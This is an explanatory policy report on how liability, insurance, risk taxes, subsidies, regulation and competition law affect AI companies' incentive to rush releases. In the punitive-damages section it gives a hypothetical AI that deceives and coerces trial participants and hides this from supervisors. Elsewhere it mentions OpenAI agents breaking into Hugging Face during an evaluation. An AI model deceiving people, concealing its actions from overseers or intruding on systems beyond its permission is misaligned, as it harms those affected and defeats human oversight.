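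Setting the charge equal to the harm a company causes may not be enough in the game. A company that speeds up while its rival is careful adds 6 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which costs the rival 12 on average. The rival also loses 30 in expected winnings, but courts don't make companies pay for taking customers from each other. The charge therefore exceeds 18 only if a catastrophe also costs people outside the two companies more than 100. The worst AI disasters would cost them far more than that, but in Gan's race model, companies that counted all the danger they created still raced for the prize.

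### Negligence and strict liability

Liability law makes a company pay for harm after it happens. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes two basic rules. Under the negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Under strict liability, it pays for every accident it causes, however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

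In the simplest case, strict liability and negligence lead to the same amount of care. Under strict liability, a company pays for every accident, so it will spend more on care as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. If a court sets reasonable care at that same level, a company under the negligence rule will take exactly that much care, because it then owes nothing.

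Negligence and strict liability can lead a company to different decisions about whether to release a model at all. Suppose a release earns $40 million, reasonable testing costs $10 million, and even a tested model has a 1% chance of doing $5 billion of harm. Under negligence, a company that has tested properly owes no damages, so it expects a profit of $30 million and releases the model. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $50 million in damages, so it doesn't release the model.

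That is the right decision for society unless other people get more than $20 million of benefit that the company can't charge for. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence partly on the grounds that such benefits are large. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) favors strict liability and would reward those benefits separately, with grants, tax credits and prizes. Weil adds that a negligence rule only obliges companies to follow established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and a company that must pay for every accident has a reason to look for better methods.

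Either rule could also make companies less willing to look for danger. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because their findings may help the people suing them. The company's lawyers might then discourage bad news from testers who already suspect that executives don't want it.

### When a company can't pay or nobody can find it

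In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 bill for damages as if it were $30,000. Similarly, the $50 billion company that could earn $200 million by releasing a month early can lose at most $50 billion. Strict liability for $1 trillion of harm therefore adds only $50 million to its expected costs, so it still releases early.

A negligence rule can work better here, because a company that takes enough care isn't liable. Suppose the model has a 0.5% chance of causing the disaster without the extra month of tests, and a 0.4% chance with it. Under strict liability, the tests lower the company's expected payment from $250 million to $200 million. That saves $50 million, less than the $200 million the company would give up by waiting. Under negligence, the tests lower the expected payment from $250 million to nothing, so the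 company waits. But this requires a court to decide that skipping the tests was negligent, and to make the company pay even for accidents that the tests might not have prevented.

The second limit is that victims may not find out who harmed them. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages in proportion, so that a company with a one in four chance of being caught pays four times the harm when it is caught. This works for moderate harm but not for catastrophes. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for the whole disaster in the example, but if it thinks investigators would trace the disaster to it only 10% of the time, it expects to pay $100 million, so it hurries. Multiplying the damages by ten wouldn't change this, because the company couldn't pay $10 trillion.

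Even the company that caused an incident may not know it did. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it had caused the Hugging Face break-in, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) points to the harder case of an AI agent with no owner to sue.

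Regulation has a different weakness, because regulators often know less about a risk than the company does. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell concluded that governments generally do best when they use liability and safety rules together.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that no court could collect damages for a true catastrophe, and proposes collecting them earlier, when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have become one. The company would then pay for the risk as well as the harm.

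In Weil's example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

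These damages are still too low if most dangerous systems never cause an accident that reveals the danger. Suppose the $50 billion company's early release has a 10% chance of causing a small accident that exposes the fault. If a court would then charge it $1 billion, the expected harm from the 0.1% risk, the company expects to pay only $100 million. Even with the $50 million it already stood to lose, it is still better off hurrying. The court would have to charge $10 billion for the company to expect to pay the full $1 billion, though a company of this size could pay that.

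Weil agrees that the proposal fails if warning accidents are unlikely. Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by stopping a model from telling detectable lies but not from deceiving people when the stakes are high. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and responds that courts should make companies pay the most for the kinds of small accidents that they can't prevent without also preventing large ones.

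American law would have to change first. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the harm. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the harm. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen, and a jury that estimated 0.02% instead of 0.2% would award a tenth as much. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least has an actual failure to study.

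### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require companies to carry liability insurance, and to carry more of it for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover the risk itself.

The insurance has to be compulsory because a company that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. If the $50 billion company bought $1 trillion of cover, 95% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

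Insurance makes the company more careful only if the insurer can check its precautions. An insurer that can check should charge $1 billion more if the company skips the extra month of testing, so the company will wait. If the insurer can't check, it must charge the same either way. The company then has even less reason to wait than it would without insurance, because the insurer would also cover the $50 billion that its owners used to risk. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004), Shavell reaches the same conclusion and adds that such requirements can shut out firms with few assets, even when their work is worth the risk.

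It's also hard to price insurance against something that has never happened. Car insurers have data on millions of past claims. Suppose AI insurers had seen 100 releases of frontier models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 3% risk, there would still have been about a 5% chance of that record. The risk per release could therefore plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 3%, and the fair premium for $1 trillion of cover could be anything up to about $30 billion per release. Many insurers would refuse to offer cover at all. Under Weil's rule, their refusal would amount to a ban on the model, imposed by companies that would lose money in a catastrophe but gain nothing from the model's wider benefits.

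The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act limits how much the owner of a nuclear plant can owe after an accident and requires the owner to carry insurance up to that limit. Later amendments require all plant owners to contribute if an accident exhausts the insurance of the plant where it happened. The public bears most of the risk beyond that.

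Some legal scholars have suggested the act as a model for AI. It ensures that victims get some money quickly, and a shared fund would give each AI company a reason to object when a rival is careless. But limiting liability weakens a company's incentive to be careful, just as a lack of assets does. If Congress limited an AI company's liability to $50 billion, even a company worth $1 trillion would count only $50 million of expected loss from hurrying, instead of $1 billion. Weil opposes the idea for this reason. Regulators can make nuclear plants safe without relying on the owners' fear of lawsuits, but they can't yet do the same for AI.

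### The law at the end of 2026

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Some states may decide that AI models are products, which would subject them to stricter rules for defects, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

In the best-known ruling, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her teenage son's suicide. The court was willing to treat the chatbot app as a product. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and four others, so no jury decided the case. Other families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged suicides. California has barred defendants from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

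Negligence law also has gaps. It usually covers physical injury, but it covers financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan notes that if a developer's carelessness led its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer might be unable to recover anything for negligence. He proposes that courts close this gap and let juries infer carelessness when a model does something plainly wrong, such as urging a child to commit suicide.

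The Hugging Face break-in has not yet led to a test of whether a company must pay for what its agents do. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in California in September, but asked for an order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers rather than for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley proposed the rule "if you break it, you pay for it." Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question.

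Strict liability has gained supporters since the break-in. Kahn (2026) lists some possible drawbacks in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Strict liability could discourage open-source AI, whose makers can't control what others do with it, and it might push AI companies to compete with their own customers.

The European Union has gone further on defective products but has dropped its main proposal on AI liability. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new product liability directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive counts makers of AI systems as manufacturers but exempts open-source software supplied non-commercially. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if the company is not at fault, but not for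 money the agent loses.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules, while the centre-right said the EU's existing AI Act was enough. One Green member wanted the rules to cover testing and development. Product liability generally applies to products a company has put on the market, so it may not cover incidents during testing, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

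### A tax on risk

A government could instead tax a company when it takes the risk, whether or not harm follows. In the release example, the tax on skipping the month of tests would be 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. The $50 billion company could pay that, although it could never pay for the disaster. Shavell gives this as an advantage of taxes and safety rules over liability. With a tax, nobody would have to trace the harm either.

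But officials would have to estimate the risk to set the tax. Weil compares AI with climate change, where a government can tax each tonne of carbon dioxide because every tonne adds about the same amount to the problem. AI risk has no such unit. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because any tax above $200 million would make the company wait. If officials put the risk at 0.03%, the tax would be $300 million and the company would still wait, but if they put it at 0.01%, the company would pay $100 million and release early. If officials relied on the company's own tests, the company would also have a strong reason to design tests that detect little risk.

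Computing power, or compute, would be much easier to tax because officials can measure it. But companies use compute to make models safer as well as more capable, so a tax on it could also reduce safety work.

### Cheaper compute and subsidies

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this problem as a race in which each company buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts every company.

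The answer depends on how quickly safety improves with compute spent on it (*α*), how quickly performance improves with compute spent on it (*β*), and how much harder a model is to make safe as its performance rises (*θ*). If a company doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2 to the power of (*α* − *θ* × *β*).

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the company starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling its compute raises that chance to 91.5%. If *θ* is 1.5, the chance falls to 88.3%, because the extra safety work doesn't keep up with the added danger from the model. Jensen and colleagues find that when the companies are identical, cheaper compute makes the race safer if *θ* is below *α* / *β* and more dangerous if it is above. A compute tax has the opposite effect in each case. Nobody has measured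 *θ* for frontier models, so a government that taxed compute to improve safety would not know whether the tax would make the race safer or more dangerous.

A government could also make compute cheaper for just one company. In this model, a very large subsidy makes the race safe, because the favoured company gets so far ahead that it can spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make things worse by encouraging the companies to race harder. The model supports subsidising the company that worries most about safety only in some cases. If one company merely fears a disaster more than its rival does, it is often better to subsidise the rival, because the rival then feels less pressure to cut corners, and the more worried company won't cut many corners to catch up.

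Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, and did not prove that they hold in general. They also assume that companies can use cheap compute however they like. For future work, they suggest studying what happens if a government offers it only to companies that agree to a certain level of safety. They describe another model, by Han and colleagues, in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but the taxes, unlike the subsidies, can hold back innovation too much.

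### Sharing the prize

These charges and subsidies mostly change the cost of taking risks. A government or the companies themselves could also reduce the reward for winning the race. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to give away a large share of any extreme profits. A company that doubts it will make such profits gives up little by signing.

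In the two-company game, a company that moves fast while its rival is careful gains 30 in expected winnings and loses 12 from the added risk. If the winner kept less than 40 of the 100 prize, the gain would be less than 12, and both companies would be careful.

The companies would still need a reason to sign. If the winner keeps 40 and both are careful, each can expect 16, compared with 20 from an unrestricted race. Signing is worthwhile only if each company values the 60 that the winner gives away at more than 4, perhaps because the money goes to causes its leaders care about.

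Bova and colleagues find that companies are more willing to pledge to donate the prize when the race is more dangerous. In a moderately dangerous race between two companies, a company gains by pledging the whole prize if it values a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. With five companies that regard losing as no better than a disaster, about 7 cents is enough. Each has a one in five chance of winning that race, and the winner has a one in three chance of avoiding a disaster, so none gives up much by pledging the prize.

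To stop companies from leaving the sacrifice to others, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, but that lets a single company block it. The clause also applies only to a company that has become extraordinarily rich, and such a company might be powerful enough to break its promise. A tax on extreme profits would not need anyone's signature, but a government would have to collect it from that same company, and a company abroad might not owe it. Neither the clause nor the tax would affect the $200 million that a company can earn by releasing an ordinary model a month early.

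## Rules that bind every competitor

A safety rule can take away the $200 million that a company earns by releasing a model a month early. But when two rivals would both rush to release, as in the first chapter's example, a law that requires both to test their models leaves each company $50 million better off and reduces expected harm to society by $2 billion. Neither company could achieve this on its own, because its rival would take its sales while it tested.

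An executive in this position could sincerely ask for the law and still want to break it, because a company gains $150 million by cheating while its rival obeys. The law works only if inspectors can measure what it requires, are likely to catch violations, and can impose a penalty larger than the gain from cheating.

If a company gains $150 million by skipping required tests and inspectors catch 30% of the companies that do so, the fine has to exceed $500 million to deter it. If they catch 90%, about $167 million is enough. A $50 billion company can pay either amount, since the fine depends on what the company gained by breaking the rule and not on how much damage a disaster could have done. Giving inspectors the power to block a release works better than a fine alone, because a company they catch never earns the money.

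It is hard to decide what a rule should measure. Inspectors can easily check that a company tested a model for a month, but the company could spend that month on useless tests. The public wants the model to be safe, but no test can establish that. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fixed list of requirements is likely to direct 95% of the effort to things that matter very little and leave out some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own policy in weeks, but a legislature may take years to change a law.

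### When a rule only slows harmless work

Some races are better left unregulated. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that choose between careful and careless development. Suppose the winner's prize is $100 million and careful development takes a year. A careless company works one and a half times as fast, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. The table shows a company's expected earnings per year of racing, in millions of dollars, assuming its income during the race is negligible. A careful company with a careless rival gets nothing, because the rival always finishes first.

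| Risk of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless, with a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

At a 60% risk, each company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so both are careless and each earns 30. A rule that made both careful would raise that to 50. At a 20% risk, the same rule would make each company earn 10 less, because the gain from working faster outweighs the danger. At a 90% risk, a company with a careful rival has no incentive to be careless, so the rule would change little.

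If careless work is *s* times as fast as careful work, the companies are better off all being careful when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*. Han and colleagues assume that companies gradually copy whichever competitors are doing well. Under that assumption, the companies end up being careful without a rule only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, a rule helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%.

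These thresholds count only what happens to the companies. If a disaster caused by the winner also did other people harm equal to the value of the prize, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to about 17%. For the disasters that worry people most, the harm to outsiders is many times the value of the prize, so a rule would be worthwhile at a far lower risk.

Regulators also have to act before they know the risk. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. If the rule lowers each company's payoff by 10 at the lower risk and raises it by 20 at the higher one, companies gain 5 on average, even if nobody outside the race gets hurt. Han and colleagues find that the case for rules weakens when the prize is very far off, because companies then depend mainly on what they earn along the way and in some conditions are more cautious than is good for them.

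### Regulating the model or the products built on it

Many people use AI through a product, such as a hospital's chatbot, that one company has built on another company's frontier model. A legislature can set a safety standard for the model, the finished product or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak standard that applies only to the finished product can make that product less safe.

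In a simplified version of their model, a developer makes its AI model safer, and then a specialist company adds more safety while adapting it. Each unit of safety brings in $100 million of revenue, which the two companies split equally. Adding *x* units costs a company $100 million × *x*². With no rule, each company adds 0.25 units, so the product has 0.5 units of safety and each company makes a profit of $18.75 million.

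Suppose the law requires the finished product to have at least 0.4 units of safety, less than the 0.5 it already has. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.4 units or leave the market. The developer then gets $20 million without spending anything, so it prefers to add nothing. Safety falls to 0.4, and the specialist's profit falls to $4 million.

A standard for the model doesn't have this effect. If the developer must add 0.4 units, the specialist still adds its 0.25, and the product has 0.65 in total. A strong standard for both companies works even better. If the developer must add 0.5 units and the finished product must have 1, each company adds 0.5 and makes $25 million. They couldn't have reached this result by promising each other to do more, because once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would have made more money by adding only 0.25.

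Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one model provider that sells to several competing companies. A minimum standard for either the provider or its customers never lowers total spending on safety, and raises it if the standard is strict enough to matter. This result probably differs from that of Laufer and colleagues because the companies agree on a price at different times in the two models. In Tsoy's model, customers negotiate the fee after the provider has done its safety work, so a provider that leaves more of the work to them gets a lower fee. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies fix their revenue shares before either does any work.

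Tsoy also finds that the provider tends to do too little safety training. Suppose ten customers each spend $1 million on training that the provider could do for all of them for $3 million. If the provider could recover only a fifth of their $10 million savings through higher fees, it would spend $3 million to earn $2 million, so it wouldn't do the training. The customers would gladly pay the provider together to do it, but each negotiates separately. A standard for the provider would solve this, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

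Both models concern faults that make a product less valuable or more costly to its seller. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. A standard for a hospital's chatbot would not reduce the risk of a criminal using the underlying model to attack a power grid, and only the model's developer can properly test for that risk. Rules to prevent catastrophic harm therefore have to apply to the frontier AI company.

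### Paying the inspectors

Governments have few people who can test a frontier model, so they could license private inspectors and require every AI company to hire one. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield called this idea regulatory markets. The government would set the targets, and the inspectors would compete to find better ways of checking whether companies meet them.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how the government should pay these inspectors. The obvious method is a bounty for each careless company an inspector catches. The alternative, called a vigilant incentive, is a fee that every inspector receives but must return after letting a careless company through.

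Suppose good inspection costs $1 million more than poor inspection and the bounty or fee is $1.2 million. Good inspectors catch 60% of careless companies and poor ones catch none. Each inspector oversees two rival companies and keeps the fee only if it catches every careless one. The table shows an inspector's expected profit in millions of dollars.

| How the AI companies behave | Bounty, good inspector | Bounty, poor inspector | Returnable fee, good inspector | Returnable fee, poor inspector |
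|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Careful only if the inspector is good | −1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because AI companies can see how much effort an inspector makes and adjust to it. With a bounty, a good inspector deters carelessness and so catches nobody and loses money. Inspectors then stop trying, and companies become careless again. With a returnable fee, a good inspector is paid for deterring carelessness. The first row shows a remaining weakness. If companies were careful regardless of the inspector's effort, inspectors would earn more by doing poor work, and some companies might then become careless again.

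Bova and colleagues assume that the government always learns when an inspector has let a careless company through. If it learned of only a quarter of these cases, the fee would have to exceed $4 million for good inspection to be profitable. They accept that the government would need its own staff to watch the market. They also warn against making inspection too strict when risks may be low. In their example, a detection rate of about 60% makes companies careful roughly when the danger justifies it.

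Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a similar idea on real auditors in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers studied 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

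Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that had broken a limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much.

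This casts doubt on audits that an AI company commissions itself, as under the White House accord. A better system could pay auditors from a fund that all AI companies contribute to, and let a public body assign them. Engineers in Gujarat only had to visit the same chimney to repeat the tests, but a second team testing an AI model would need access to the same model.

### The laws at the end of 2026

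| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Effect on the incentive to hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Very small; it mainly discloses risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Very small; it mainly discloses risk |
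| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, with an independent audit every year from 2028 | Small, but audits could expose cheating |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | For the most powerful models, test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure them | Moderate, if regulators use their powers |
| US federal practice | Since June 2026 | Let officials test new models, and limit a release when they ask | Potentially strong, but unpredictable |

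The New York law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's maximum fine is also $1 million. A company that could earn $200 million by skipping a month of tests would still skip them, even if it were certain to be fined $1 million. Law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has required of large frontier developers. Amodei calls all three state laws transparency legislation, and Anthropic supported them. The laws make broken promises easier to spot and could correct mistaken beliefs about how much testing rivals do, but none of them makes a company wait until its model passes a test.

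The EU's penalties are much larger. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3% is about $2 billion. A 10% chance of that fine would cancel a $200 million gain. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But while the Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks, it sets no score that a model has to reach. A company that hurried could argue that it had done enough, and the Commission would have to prove otherwise.

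American regulators can also use older laws. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. If the FTC treated a broken safety promise as deception, companies would have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

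### Approval without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials get access for up to 30 days before a company shares a model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reports that an earlier proposal gave officials 90 days. It adds that the public may wait longer than 30 days for a model because the partners usually get it first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial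 Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major companies decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the danger.

The administration soon went further when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, forcing the company to withdraw them until 1 July. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a wide launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, in practice, companies now need permission to release models, whatever the order says. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article by the same author, repeats the phrase "de facto licensing" and notes that the administration still hadn't published its framework.

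Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme that Congress had not authorized. But a company that sells to the government, or fears export controls, may obey a request that no court would enforce.

This practice reduces the incentive to hurry, because a company gains little by finishing a model early if officials may hold it back. But it doesn't give companies a clear standard to meet. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, calling the approval system "opaque, almost vibes-based". AI companies already act on what they think customers and investors want, and now they have to guess what officials want too. They might respond by doing more safety testing, or by trying harder to stay on good terms with the White House.

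A restriction on only one company can also help its rival. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could block one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a competitor that the president's family had invested in. Nobody has shown that this happened in June, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders can't check whether officials treat every company alike while the criteria remain secret.

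### The case for compulsory testing

In his June 2026 essay, published the same month as these interventions, Amodei argued for a law that would do openly what the administration was doing informally. He thinks lawmakers were right to start with transparency, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. By 2026, he writes, Mythos had shown that the risk of cyberattacks was real, and biological risks might soon follow. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve before they carry passengers.

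Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The testers could be officials or licensed private companies. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with safeguards against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

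A law that required tests before release would remove the gain from skipping them, because a company that skipped them couldn't release its model. Companies would still gain from finishing first, so they could race to the testing stage and press the testers to work quickly. The law could also miss dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. To prevent that kind of incident, inspectors would need to check how companies contain their models during development.

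Anthropic has a commercial interest in the proposal. It already pays for much of this testing, so a common rule would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. That interest doesn't make the rule a bad one, because a company that wants to be careful also has good reason to campaign for it. In the example of the two rivals, such a company gains more from a rule than from any promise it could make alone.

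In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that resembled parts of this plan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group criticised that draft for doing too little about advanced AI. Congress could give companies less reason to hurry by replacing state disclosure laws with compulsory testing, but if it replaced them with weaker duties, the public would lose information and get little in return.

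### Whether companies would move elsewhere

Opponents of strict rules argue that companies will move their work to places with looser rules. The think tank AEI writes that European technology regulation has delayed product launches, discouraged investment and left European consumers behind. It adds that an American licensing system could protect established companies from newcomers.

Rules about what a company sells are harder to escape than rules about how it develops models, because it can move development elsewhere but can't avoid the sales rules without giving up customers. The EU's rules cover any company that offers its models in the EU, including one based in California. If EU customers bring in $5 billion a year and obeying the rules costs $500 million, the company will stay. It may launch later in Europe than elsewhere, as AEI complains, but then much of the burden falls on European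 customers, and the company's research stays where it is.

Strict rules can also spread from one place to others. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Congress had allowed California to set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them because they didn't want to lose such a large market. Other states later adopted California's limits, and Congress raised the national standard to match them in 1990. German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for the American market, supported stricter limits in Europe.

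The effect depends on the strict market being large and on companies finding it cheaper to make one product for everyone. The second condition partly holds for frontier models. Training a separate model for each country would be very expensive, and once a company has tested a model for European regulators, it can use the results anywhere. But a filter that blocks dangerous requests is software that a company could switch off outside Europe at almost no cost. Strict jurisdictions are therefore more likely to raise worldwide standards for training and testing than for filters.

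American states have so far moved towards stricter rules. New York followed California but set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. But in December 2025 the federal government sought to discourage state AI rules through an executive order, which also called for a federal law to override them (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

Moving research would be harder than moving a head office. A frontier company depends on huge data centres that take years to build, and on staff who may not want to emigrate. A country offering looser rules would also need enough electricity and the US government's permission to import the best American chips. A company could overcome these obstacles over ten years, so a very costly rule on development might drive some work abroad, but a company probably wouldn't move to avoid a month of testing before release.

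### The fear of losing to China

American rules also can't directly slow research in China. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, warned that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign customers. OpenAI complied with the government's request to limit GPT-5.6, but said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default.

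How much a rule on American AI companies helps China depends on whether it delays releases or research. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and a new law makes them test each finished model for a month before release. Their researchers can work on the next model during that month. Every release comes a month later, so customers see a lead of five months instead of six, but the lead doesn't shrink by another month with each model. The companies lose some revenue, so they have somewhat less money for research. If the law instead halved the speed of American research while Chinese companies kept going at full speed, the lead would eventually disappear.

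The two-company game gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff when a rule binds only one company. If both companies are fast and a rule makes one of them careful, the risk of catastrophe falls by 7 percentage points, but the rival's chance of winning rises by 30. The rule is worthwhile if the rival's victory would be less than about a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. People who expect Chinese leadership in AI to be only a commercial setback should therefore accept the rule in this example, while those who expect it to bring permanent dictatorship may not.

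Amodei takes the danger of authoritarian rule very seriously and still wants compulsory testing. He would protect America's lead by tightening controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He would also have democracies form a coalition with compatible safety standards, and other countries that joined would get access to chips and other benefits. A longer lead would give American companies more time to test. But chip controls might make China less willing to agree to common limits, and without its agreement a rule can't bind every competitor.

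Chinese companies also publish the weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) of some of their best models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. A test that keeps an American model off the market prevents less harm if criminals can download a Chinese model that is just as good at hacking. Rules on how American companies contain their own agents don't have this weakness. They would have reduced the chance of the break-in at Hugging Face whatever models Chinese companies had published.

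## Changing the number of competitors or letting them cooperate

Governments can also change how many companies compete to build AI, or what those companies may agree on. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) favours many independent rivals. It lets regulators block mergers between competitors and forbids competitors to agree on how much they will sell. This helps customers, because companies that compete charge less and try harder. But if rivalry makes AI companies rush, a policy that keeps many of them in the market could also make AI more dangerous.

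### Speed, safety and the number of companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe hurts every company, including those that lost the race. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

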